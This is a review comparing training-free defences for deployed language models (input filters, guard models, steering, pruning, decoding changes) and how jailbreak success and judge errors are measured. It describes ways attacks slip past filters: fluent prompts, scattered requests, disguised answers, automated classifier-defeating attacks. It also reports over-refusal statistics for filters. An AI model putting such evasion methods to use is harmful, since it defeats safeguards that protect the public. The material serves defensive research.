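# Training-free ways of hardening deployed language models against misuse: a comparison

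## What training-free hardening is and how it is measured

Training-free hardening means making a deployed language model harder to misuse without retraining it. The usual fix for a model that gives dangerous help is more training, which takes curated examples, graphics processors and time. Many companies that run chatbots lack these resources, or rent a model they cannot retrain. Training-free methods instead act on the input text, the numbers the model computes while processing it, the model's stored weights, or the choice of each output word. Most of them target jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help that its training taught it to refuse. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 papers proposing such methods, all from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Of these, 22 aimed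 to reduce unsafe answers or jailbreaks.

### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user asks a company's chatbot to write a phishing email. The company's software places the request in a template, after a system message (standing instructions that the user does not see). Filtering happens at this point, before the model processes the prompt. A guard model, a separate classifier, may read the prompt and block it, or the software may reword the prompt or add a safety reminder. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) treats blocking and rewording as separate stages of defence, because only a reworded prompt reaches the model.

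The model then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. No layer replaces it; each one adds its own output, so that for layer $l$

$$X^{l+1} = X^{l} + \text{output of layer } l .$$

The running sum $X$ is the residual stream, and its values for a token at a given layer are that token's activations. Steering acts here. While the model runs, the operator adds a fixed vector $v$ to the stream at chosen layers,

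$$\hat{X}^{l} = X^{l} + \alpha v ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Researchers commonly get $v$ by subtraction, as Si and colleagues describe: they average the activations over examples of the behaviour they want, do the same for the behaviour they do not want, and take the difference.

A layer's contribution to the residual stream depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training. Refusal-direction editing and pruning both change the weights once, before any request arrives. The refusal direction is a direction in activation space whose strength tracks whether the model refuses. Refusal-direction editing changes the weights so that the layers add more of this direction to the stream. Pruning sets chosen weights to zero.

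After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities, the software picks one token, and the whole process runs again for the next. Decoding methods change the scores just before the pick. A common version subtracts the scores of a reference model,

$$\tilde{z}_t = z_t - \lambda\, z_t^{\text{ref}} ,$$

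where $z_t$ are the logits at step $t$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The reference can be the same model under a prompt that invites bad behaviour, so that the words a misbehaving model would favour lose ground. Once the answer is complete, a guard model can read that as well before the user sees it.

### Where refusals come from, and what a jailbreak does to them

Pretraining only teaches a model to continue text, so a newly pretrained model does not consistently refuse harmful requests. Developers then fine-tune it on conversations in which the assistant declines such requests. They often follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly.

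Such training makes the model tend to refuse. The phishing request produces activations that make the opening words of a refusal more probable than the opening words of an email, but no code checks the request against a list. *GUARD-SLM* (2026), a paper on defending small models, notes that this training needs costly human annotation and may still fail on jailbreaks it did not cover.

Luo and Han, following earlier work by Wei and colleagues, trace jailbreaks to a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, both of which training rewards. A jailbreak is a prompt that leads the model to put following the instruction ahead of avoiding harm. More capable models are also better at following malicious instructions, so improving general ability does not remove the vulnerability. Attackers may use fixed templates, have another language model write the prompts, or optimise text against one model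 and reuse it on another.

### Two senses of "training-free"

Si and colleagues use "training-free" in a strict sense, for methods that work without gradient-based optimisation. A gradient is the calculation that shows how to change each number in a model to reduce its error, and training consists mostly of repeating that calculation. Their rule also covers helper models, so a method does not qualify if anyone had to compute gradients to build its guard model, even when the protected model stays untouched. In the looser sense common in the field, a method counts as training-free as long as nobody trains the protected model.

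Several well-known defences pass only the loose test. Guard models such as Llama Guard are language models fine-tuned to classify text. *SafeDecoding* (2024) combines the original model's word probabilities with those of a safer copy as each word is chosen. It fails the strict test because the copy is fine-tuned, though only on 36 harmful queries in 18 categories and the model's answers to them. Other methods can pass or fail the strict test depending on how they are carried out. A steering vector passes if it comes from subtracting averages but fails if it comes from gradient descent. Similarly, a safety reminder passes if a person wrote it but fails if a gradient search found it, even though either way it is just a few words in the prompt.

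For a company that can download a guard model, the loose sense of "training-free" probably matters more, because someone else has already trained the model. The strict sense starts to matter when a new kind of misuse appears that the guard does not recognise, because someone then has to retrain it.

### What access each method needs

A customer who reaches a model through a commercial interface usually sends and receives only text. That is enough to filter prompts, add instructions and check finished answers. Si and colleagues conclude that such a customer can use only input-level methods, but that is because the output-level methods in their survey mostly work on logits rather than finished answers.

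Some defenders can only read a model's activations, while others can also change them. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) assumes a defender who can read the output of every intermediate layer but cannot alter the model's training. Read access is enough to detect a suspicious prompt, but steering also requires write access because it changes activations during computation. Anyone who holds the weights can do both, and can also edit or prune the model. Many developers have this level of access to an open-weight model but cannot afford to retrain it.

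| Method | Where it acts | Least access needed | Training-free in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | The prompt, before the model runs | Text | Only without a trained guard model |
| Activation steering | The residual stream, during the run | Activations, to read and write | Yes, if the vector comes from averages |
| Refusal-direction editing | Weight matrices, once, beforehand | Weights | Yes, if the edit needs no gradients |
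| Pruning | Chosen weights, once, beforehand | Weights | Yes, if choosing the weights needs no gradients |
| Decoding intervention | The logits, at every token | Logits | Only if nobody trained a helper model |

### Counting successful attacks

The standard measure of jailbreak resistance is the attack success rate, and at least three different quantities go by that name. Take a set $D$ of harmful goals, and let an attacker make $N$ attempts at each. Write $I(Q_{d,n}) = 1$ if attempt $n$ at goal $d$ obtains a harmful answer, and 0 if it does not. The average over attempts is

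$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_{d}\sum_{n} I(Q_{d,n})}{|D|\, N} .$$

The share of goals for which any of the $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{@N} = \frac{\sum_{d} \max_{n} I(Q_{d,n})}{|D|} .$$

Many attacks also come in several variants, and an attack with twenty variants gets more chances than an attack with one. Luo and Han therefore fix the total number of queries and count a goal as lost if any variant $v$ succeeds on any attempt within that budget:

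$$\mathrm{ASR}_{@\text{max}\_q} = \frac{\sum_{d} \max_{n,v} I(Q_{d,n,v})}{|D|} .$$

Suppose an attacker has 100 goals and each attempt at a goal independently has a 5% chance of success. The average success rate per attempt is 5%, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a goal succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. Against the same model, the attacker therefore reaches about 40 of the goals within ten attempts at each, and about 92 within fifty.

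Real attempts are not independent. Luo and Han sent 100 harmful goals to Llama 3.1 8B as plain requests, without jailbreaks. Between 7% and 8% of single attempts succeeded, regardless of how many attempts they made per goal. Sixteen goals succeeded at least once within 5 attempts, 22 within 15, 26 within 36 and 27 within 80. If the attempts had been independent, with a 7% chance of success each, nearly all 100 goals would have succeeded at least once within 80. Evidently the model answered a minority of the goals some of the time and refused the rest nearly every time. The success rate per attempt and the share of goals that succeed at least once therefore cannot be calculated from each other.

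Published comparisons have nonetheless mixed success rates based on different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a paper by Huang and colleagues that reported 89% success for a new attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack kept the best of 392 sampled answers per goal, while the established one used a single answer. If each attempt at a goal has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%.

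Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each, with the randomness of its word choice set high, and reached a success rate of 83%. Luo and Han got 9% from the same model in 80 attempts. The two tests used different randomness settings, judges and lists of goals. The goals may explain part of the gap, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of ten prompts on political activities in the list they used clearly broke the policy it was meant to break.

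Defences that work by detection also need a measure of missed attacks, because an attack can fool the model and still be detected. The paper on manifold trajectory kinetics multiplies the attack success rate by the share of attacks that the detector misses. This gives the exact rate of undetected successes only if the detector catches successful and failed attacks equally often, which may not be true.

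### Who decides that an attack worked

Each $I$ in these formulas is a verdict, rarely given by a person. The simplest automatic judge searches the answer for refusal phrases. Si and colleagues' list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also single words such as "illegal" and "harmful". An attack counts as successful if the answer contains none of the listed terms. A harm classifier instead judges whether the answer gives harmful help.

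*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts answers into refusal, harmful compliance, non-harmful compliance and incoherent text. Phrase matching counts everything except refusal as a success for the attacker, while a harm classifier should count only harmful compliance. Phrase matching can also mistake a harmful answer for a refusal if it gives full instructions but adds that they are illegal. The difference between the two methods matters especially when a defence damages the model. In one test, Si and colleagues edited the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model, which then refused no harmful requests but also got the lowest possible score for conversation, so it had probably stopped writing coherent text.

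The choice of judge may matter less when ranking models. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared a keyword judge with a language-model judge on 38,947 answers from 79 models. The keyword judge gave higher success rates, but the two judges ranked the models in much the same order (rank correlation 0.87).

Classifiers and language-model judges make mistakes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked four judges against human labels on 596 answers. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful goals, caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was not harmful. Three small general-purpose chat models, prompted to act as judges, caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. The classifier therefore overstates attack success, and the chat models can badly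 understate it.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found that the automatic judges it tested did little better than chance against 6,642 human labels. By contrast, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers, and Luo and Han found the HarmBench classifier right on 82% of sampled answers from undefended models and 90% from defended ones. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the samples. Schwinn and colleagues had people label only answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Judges seem to be decent on an ordinary mix of answers but poor on contested ones.

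Contested answers matter most when an attack needs only one success in many attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will report a successful attack on about 39% of goals after 50 attempts at each, even if the model never gave harmful help. Schwinn and colleagues advise collecting several flagged answers per goal before concluding that the attack succeeded.

Comparing a model with and without a defence brings a further difficulty. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, then by the formula of Chouldechova and colleagues the reported rate is on average

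$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha) ,$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless answers it flags. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It still reports 60% for one and 46% for the other, because its errors lean in different directions. A defence changes the style of a model's answers, so it can shift the judge's errors along with the model's behaviour.

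### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and tailors the attack to it. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but has no access to its weights or gradients. The non-adaptive attacker knows nothing about the defence and uses a fixed attack.

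Testing a defence against older attacks has some value, because some people who misuse a chatbot will only copy prompts they find online. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences for systems that look up documents, goes slightly too far in holding that such tests establish nothing. It also warns that a defence can appear robust simply because it is unusual. The gap between results against fixed and adaptive attacks can be large. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) ran two adaptive attacks on HarmBench goals against defences that included Llama Guard 3. It reports that a guard that keeps a fixed attack's success rate near zero fails in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapts.

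Attacks can also be more or less adaptive. The one in *TriShieldRAG* exploits a single known fact about the defence, and the paper calls this attack minimal. Other attackers get detailed feedback or the weights. Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, so their success rates are little guide to how well an attacker who has studied the filter would do.

### What a defence costs, and the four criteria

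A model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. Researchers therefore also measure capability cost, the loss in quality on ordinary tasks. It includes over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. Four tests come up again and again:

- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.
- GSM8K consists of school-level mathematics problems in words, most of which take several steps.
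- MT-Bench is a set of conversations of more than one turn, which a language model grades, usually out of ten.
- XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, and the fewer of them a model refuses, the better.

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) gives the example of an XSTest prompt about the best way to steal a car in a video game.

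These tests also have limits. Llama 2 7B scored 23.7% on MMLU in Si and colleagues' set-up before they applied any defence. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the score could not show whether a defence damaged the model. Measured over-refusal again depends on the judge. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) counts refusals by keywords, while *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) uses a guard model.

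Jailbreak resistance and capability cost are the first two criteria for comparing the five methods. The third, reversibility, is whether an operator can switch the defence off and recover the exact original model, and how quickly. Si and colleagues count easy rollback among the advantages of training-free methods in general, but deleting a sentence from a prompt is easier than restoring zeroed weights. The fourth, transparency, is whether an outsider can read what the defence does and whether the operator can tell why it acted on a particular request. Operators can log and version any of these interventions, but an auditor can learn more from a log entry that records a safety instruction in English than from one that records a vector of several thousand numbers.

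## The case for filtering what goes into the model

An input filter is a separate program that runs before the model, and its proponents see that separation as its main advantage. The filter needs only the text of the prompt, so it works with any model, including one that a company rents through an API. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a request that passes gets the same answer as it would have without the filter. When somebody finds a new jailbreak, the operator can update the filter without changing the model.

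An operator can move a filter's threshold or add a written rule within hours, but updating a trained filter takes longer. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned within three weeks with a new classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often.

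### Perplexity filters

Some jailbreaks contain a string of gibberish that an automatic search has found to work. People rarely write such strings, so a filter can look for improbable text. For a prompt of $n$ tokens to which a language model gives the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n} .$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the text was on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens.

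Suppose a prompt has four tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.2. Their product is 0.001, so the prompt's perplexity is $0.001^{-1/4} \approx 5.6$. Adding four tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 0.0001, lowers the product to $10^{-19}$ and raises the perplexity to $(10^{-19})^{-1/8} \approx 237$. A filter with a threshold of 100 would pass the first prompt and block the second.

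Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested this filter and a windowed version, which scores short stretches of the prompt separately. Windows help because the ordinary text in a long prompt lowers its overall perplexity, even if it contains some gibberish. If the same four improbable tokens follow 96 ordinary ones with a perplexity of 5.6, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 7.6, while a window over the last four tokens has a perplexity of 10,000.

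Both versions caught every gibberish prompt in that test but let through every plainly worded harmful request. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and a request for bomb-making instructions can be written in predictable English. The filter also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, which is a high false-positive rate for a defense that protects against only one family of attacks.

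Fluent jailbreaks get past perplexity filters. In the 2024 tests of SafeDecoding on Vicuna, an early open-weight chat model, a perplexity filter cut the success rate of one gibberish-suffix attack from 100% to 0%, but a fluent attack's success rate stayed at 88%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of input-side defences, ran a perplexity detector over 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts at five thresholds. It flagged none of them, and 346 of the attempts succeeded. The audit treats this as a mistake in deployment more than in design, because the detector's makers had warned that it fails on prompts written by people.

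Attackers who rely on gibberish can adapt too. When Jain and colleagues tuned the attack to evade the filter, it could get past the whole-prompt version almost every time and the windowed version less reliably. But the tuned prompts were worse at jailbreaking the model, so a filter may weaken even the attacks that evade it.

### Guard models and rewritten prompts

A guard model scores each prompt by how harmful the request is, and the operator blocks prompts that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic calls the zone between misuse and harmless requests a safety margin, and a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

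Guards vary a lot in size. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters and adds almost nothing to the cost of running a chatbot. WildGuard has 7 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard has 20 billion, more than many of the models a small company would want to protect.

Rewriting the prompt, by adding a safety reminder or a few examples of refusals, does not itself block any requests. The model still decides whether to refuse, and jailbreaks target that decision. Rewriting needs no second model, and anyone can read the added text, except in versions that add a string produced by an automatic search.

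### Fifteen defences against the same attacks

Luo and Han put filters, rewriting and output guards through the same tests. They tried 19 attacks on six undefended models and kept five effective ones of different kinds. From 15 defences and many combinations of them, they dropped those that did the most damage to ordinary answers. They then ran the five attacks against the rest, with 100 harmful goals and a budget of between 5 and 80 queries per goal, depending on the kind of attack. For each defence they report the average relative cut in attack success,

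$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_a - \mathrm{ASR}'_a}{\mathrm{ASR}_a} ,$$

where $A$ is the set of attacks, $\mathrm{ASR}_a$ the success rate of attack $a$ without the defence and $\mathrm{ASR}'_a$ its success rate with it. The target models were Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two old models that are easy to jailbreak and so leave plenty of room for a defence to show an effect.

They measured utility on three other models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, using AlpacaEval. This benchmark uses a language model to compare each model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model, and counts how often each model's answers win.

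| Defence | Type | Cut in attack success | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Guard | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) | Guard | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| WildGuard (7B) | Guard | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Perplexity filter | Filter | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | Two guards | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| Those two and GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Three guards | 94.2% | −9.9% |
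| Example refusals | Rewriting | 12.1% | −1.5% |
| Safety reminder | Rewriting | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| Example refusals, then reminder | Rewriting | 30.5% | −13.9% |
| Optimised suffix (RPO) | Rewriting | 2.2% | −16.3% |

The smallest guard seems to offer the best trade-off, since it removed about half of the attack success with almost no loss of utility. Adding it to WildGuard caused no further loss. The perplexity filter's 19.2% reduction came from a single attack, whose success rate fell from over 90% to 2% or less, while the rates for the other four barely changed.

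Rewriting helped much less, and its effect depended heavily on the model. Example refusals followed by a reminder cut one attack's success rate from 100% to 22% on GPT-3.5, but with Vicuna the same attack still succeeded on every goal.

Averages over several attacks overstate how well a defence works, because a real attacker can choose the attack that succeeds. Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard together cut the success rate of two of the five attacks to zero and of a third attack to 3%. But an attack in which another language model rewrites the request still succeeded on 43% of the goals on Vicuna and 57% on GPT-3.5. Against an attacker who knows this, the pair is roughly half as effective as its 86.7% average suggests.

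Output guards fail against different attacks than input guards do. With Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard checking the output, that same attack succeeded on only about 10% of goals. An attack that hides the request inside a template succeeded on about 55% of goals against them, but only about 10% against the two input guards. This is the study's best argument for using both kinds. Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard on the input, with Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on the output, cut attack success by 94.6% and utility by 7.8%. The combination that Luo and Han recommend for security-critical systems adds a reminder and a third output guard, and cuts attack success by 97.4%. It needs extra models totaling 43 billion parameters and adds about two seconds to each answer.

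Luo and Han then tested three recommended combinations on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 200 mostly different goals. The two input guards alone cut attack success by 90.4% and 84.8% respectively, and the largest combination cut it by 100% and 96.3%. The agreement with the earlier results is encouraging, but for GPT-5.4-mini there is little data behind it. Without any defence, three of the five attacks succeeded on only 4 to 15 of the 200 goals, yet each has the same weight in the average as either of the two attacks that worked well.

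The measures of harm to ordinary use also conflict. The two input guards blocked only 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts on both newer models, but utility fell by 6.3% on one model and 10.1% on the other. An input guard does not change the answers to prompts it lets through, so a drop that large suggests that the guards blocked a fair number of everyday instructions. By contrast, the largest combination rejected about 8% of the XSTest prompts, but utility hardly changed. Developers should probably test a guard on a sample of their own traffic before relying on either measure.

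Luo and Han used only single-prompt attacks, leaving out jailbreaks that build up over several turns. None of the attacks was tailored to get past a particular guard. They also left out the strongest commercial models, where the attacks hardly ever worked in pilot runs.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested its filters against people who knew how the defence worked and had money to gain by breaking it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and restricted content. On chemical weapons, for instance, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts advice on purifying controlled chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote prompts and answers of both kinds, and the researchers produced more examples by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them. They then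 fine-tuned two language models on this data. One classifies the prompt, and the other scores the answer token by token and stops it once the score crosses a threshold. Because both classifiers had to be fine-tuned, the system is training-free only in the loose sense.

For the main test, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all dangerous questions in a field. About 183 of them actively took part. They knew the system's architecture and spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

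That prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for practical use. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more practical version, this time against chemical weapons. It raised Claude's refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. Anthropic later reported that jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4%. However, an automatic procedure generated the jailbreaks in this test, and the red-teamers never attacked the practical version. The impressive human test and the low refusal rate thus belong to different systems. Anthropic also says that a bug bounty produced one universal jailbreak.

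A smaller result from Sharma and colleagues is that most of the classifiers' protection came from filtering the input. They replayed a random sample of the red-teamers' queries against different parts of the defence. About 14% succeeded against Claude with only its ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier on, and 0.5% with both classifiers on.

Later testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request over harmless-looking text to slip it past the input classifier, or get answers in disguised wording that looked innocent without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt and then reads the answer together with it. This used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, so they added a lighter first stage that screens every exchange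 and sends only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

In the final version the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the protected model's own activations:

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b) .$$

Here $\psi_t$ holds the activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token.

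| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious breach, meaning an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, on which the classifiers ran without blocking anything. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation.

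The fall in cost is certain, but the gain in robustness is less so because the counts are so small. At the older system's rate of 13 breaches in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 breaches on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Different people also tested each system, and the questions changed along the way.

The successor also checks answers, so it is no longer strictly an input filter. Its probe needs the model's activations, so a company that rents a model through an interface could not build it. Anthropic's engineers had every resource available and moved beyond filtering prompts alone, which counts against relying on an input filter where anything more is possible.

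A filter also protects only the traffic that goes through it. In the first red-teaming effort, researchers traced an apparent universal jailbreak to a software error that had let out up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. A larger gap came to light in August 2026, when *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 11 months of contractor traffic that had bypassed the classifiers.

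### Rare misuse and false alarms

Refusal rates of 0.38% or 0.05% may seem needlessly strict targets. They matter because few people who use a chatbot want to misuse it. Suppose that a service receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and that its filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then blocks 900 malicious requests and $0.01 \times 999{,}000 = 9{,}990$ harmless ones. The share of blocked requests that are malicious is

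$$\frac{900}{900 + 9{,}990} \approx 8\% .$$

For every attacker it stops, this filter turns away eleven ordinary users.

If 1,000 of every million requests are malicious, raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would stop 90 more of them, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would avoid blocking about 9,000 harmless requests. Anthropic's final system, with a refusal rate of 0.05%, would block at most about 500 harmless requests per million, compared with around 440,000 at the first prototype's rate of 44%.

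A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which Claude Fable 5 rates the safety of its own conversations. At that rate, the check flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful. Anthropic uses the check for monitoring and runs it after the model has answered, so a false alarm does not prevent the user from getting an answer.

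A filter that blocks has less room for error, but an operator can make its mistakes less disruptive. The two-stage design sends suspicious exchanges to a better classifier. Its probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused about 1% of those escalated exchanges. On Fable 5, Anthropic uses another method, sending blocked requests to a different model, Opus 4.8, and notifying the user.

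### Why no cheap filter can catch everything

Better engineering cannot remove every gap in an input filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The paper considers only faster filters because an operator with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use that filter instead of the model.

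The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a tool from cryptography. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a fixed amount of computation, and nobody knows a shortcut. One version requires squaring a number repeatedly. Each step needs the previous result, so extra computers do not speed it up.

Given any source of varied, harmless prompts, Ball and colleagues construct a second source whose prompts look the same but carry a harmful instruction locked inside a puzzle. They also construct a model that runs long enough to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter with much less computing time cannot solve it, so it cannot tell the two sources apart. If the filter blocks the harmful prompts, it must block the harmless ones at nearly the same rate.

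Giving the filter more time does not always help. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the result extends to every filter that runs in time polynomial in the prompt's length, which includes any practical filter. Another theorem covers software that rewrites prompts, if it can make only certain kinds of edit. A similar limit applies to output filters, but only where the harm in an answer is itself hard to recognise.

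These results rest on unproven assumptions that cryptographers widely accept. A more serious limitation is that the model in the proof is artificial, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge. They prove that such a model exists, but we can't infer from this how often a guard in front of Claude or Llama would fail. They argue that flaws that look contrived tend to turn up in practice. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a weakness that people had regarded as theoretical.

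The experiments give some support to the general idea. The scattered requests that got past Anthropic's input classifier worked because Claude could reassemble what the classifier had missed. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. However, the theorem applies to filters outside the model, and a probe on the model's activations uses computation that an outside filter lacks the resources to perform.

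### Raising the attacker's cost

Most people who build filters would accept that some attacks will get through, but they argue that a filter does its job if it makes misuse slow, unreliable or conspicuous. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a dangerous project of many steps, each of which needs a detailed answer from the model. Their best red-teamer got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance at each step, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This calculation overstates the strength of the defence because it assumes that the steps are independent, whereas a jailbreak that works on one question often works on the next.

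Evading a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions, of which it normally answered 74.2% correctly. When they put the questions in the form of two attacks that get past classifiers, its accuracy fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Since the drop depended on the attack, an attacker may find a third method that reduces accuracy less.

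The difficulty of an attack can also be measured by the time it takes. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested. For some models, though, the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

Automation could undo part of that gain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, describes the first fully automated attack to defeat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The attack also defeated the input classifier that OpenAI uses with GPT-5. The score on a set of harmful biology questions was the share of specific technical details in the answers. Against Anthropic's system, the attack raised the average score from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with some extra prompting. Against OpenAI's classifier, the average reached 75.6%. The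 runs cost about $330 and $210, respectively.

Almost anyone could afford to defeat a filter at these prices. The remaining obstacles are the skill required and the risk of detection. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. It also took 660,000 queries against one system and 800,000 against the other, and OpenAI, at least, had exempted the accounts from bans. The institute expects that repeated flags would soon have got an ordinary account banned. It therefore advises companies to look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each one separately. An operator that runs a guard model but never reviews what it blocks gives up most of this protection.

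## The case for steering the model's activations

An outside filter works only from text. The model computes much more about each request, and its activations often contain signs that the request is harmful even when the model complies. Anthropic's final filter reads these signs with a probe. Steering strengthens them while the model runs, so that the model itself refuses.

Two findings support the idea. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, trained a linear probe on activations that could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones with high accuracy across the layers, using plain requests without jailbreaks. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak template around them. The 25 components of Llama 3.1 8B's activations that the template changed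 most consistently all grew weaker. If jailbreaks work largely by weakening signals that the model would otherwise produce, adding those signals back could restore the refusal.

The strongest argument for steering is that it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody can train a model or a filter against every possible jailbreak, and propose controlling the model's behaviour directly. The operator can also adjust the steering strength without changing the weights, raising it for a children's tutoring service, lowering it for a security company, or setting it to zero.

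### Building a steering vector

To strengthen refusal, the operator takes the average activation over refusals and subtracts the average over compliant answers. The result is the steering vector $v$, which the software adds to each activation $h$ at the chosen layer with strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v .$$

This works to the extent that refusal follows a single direction in activation space, as Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024.

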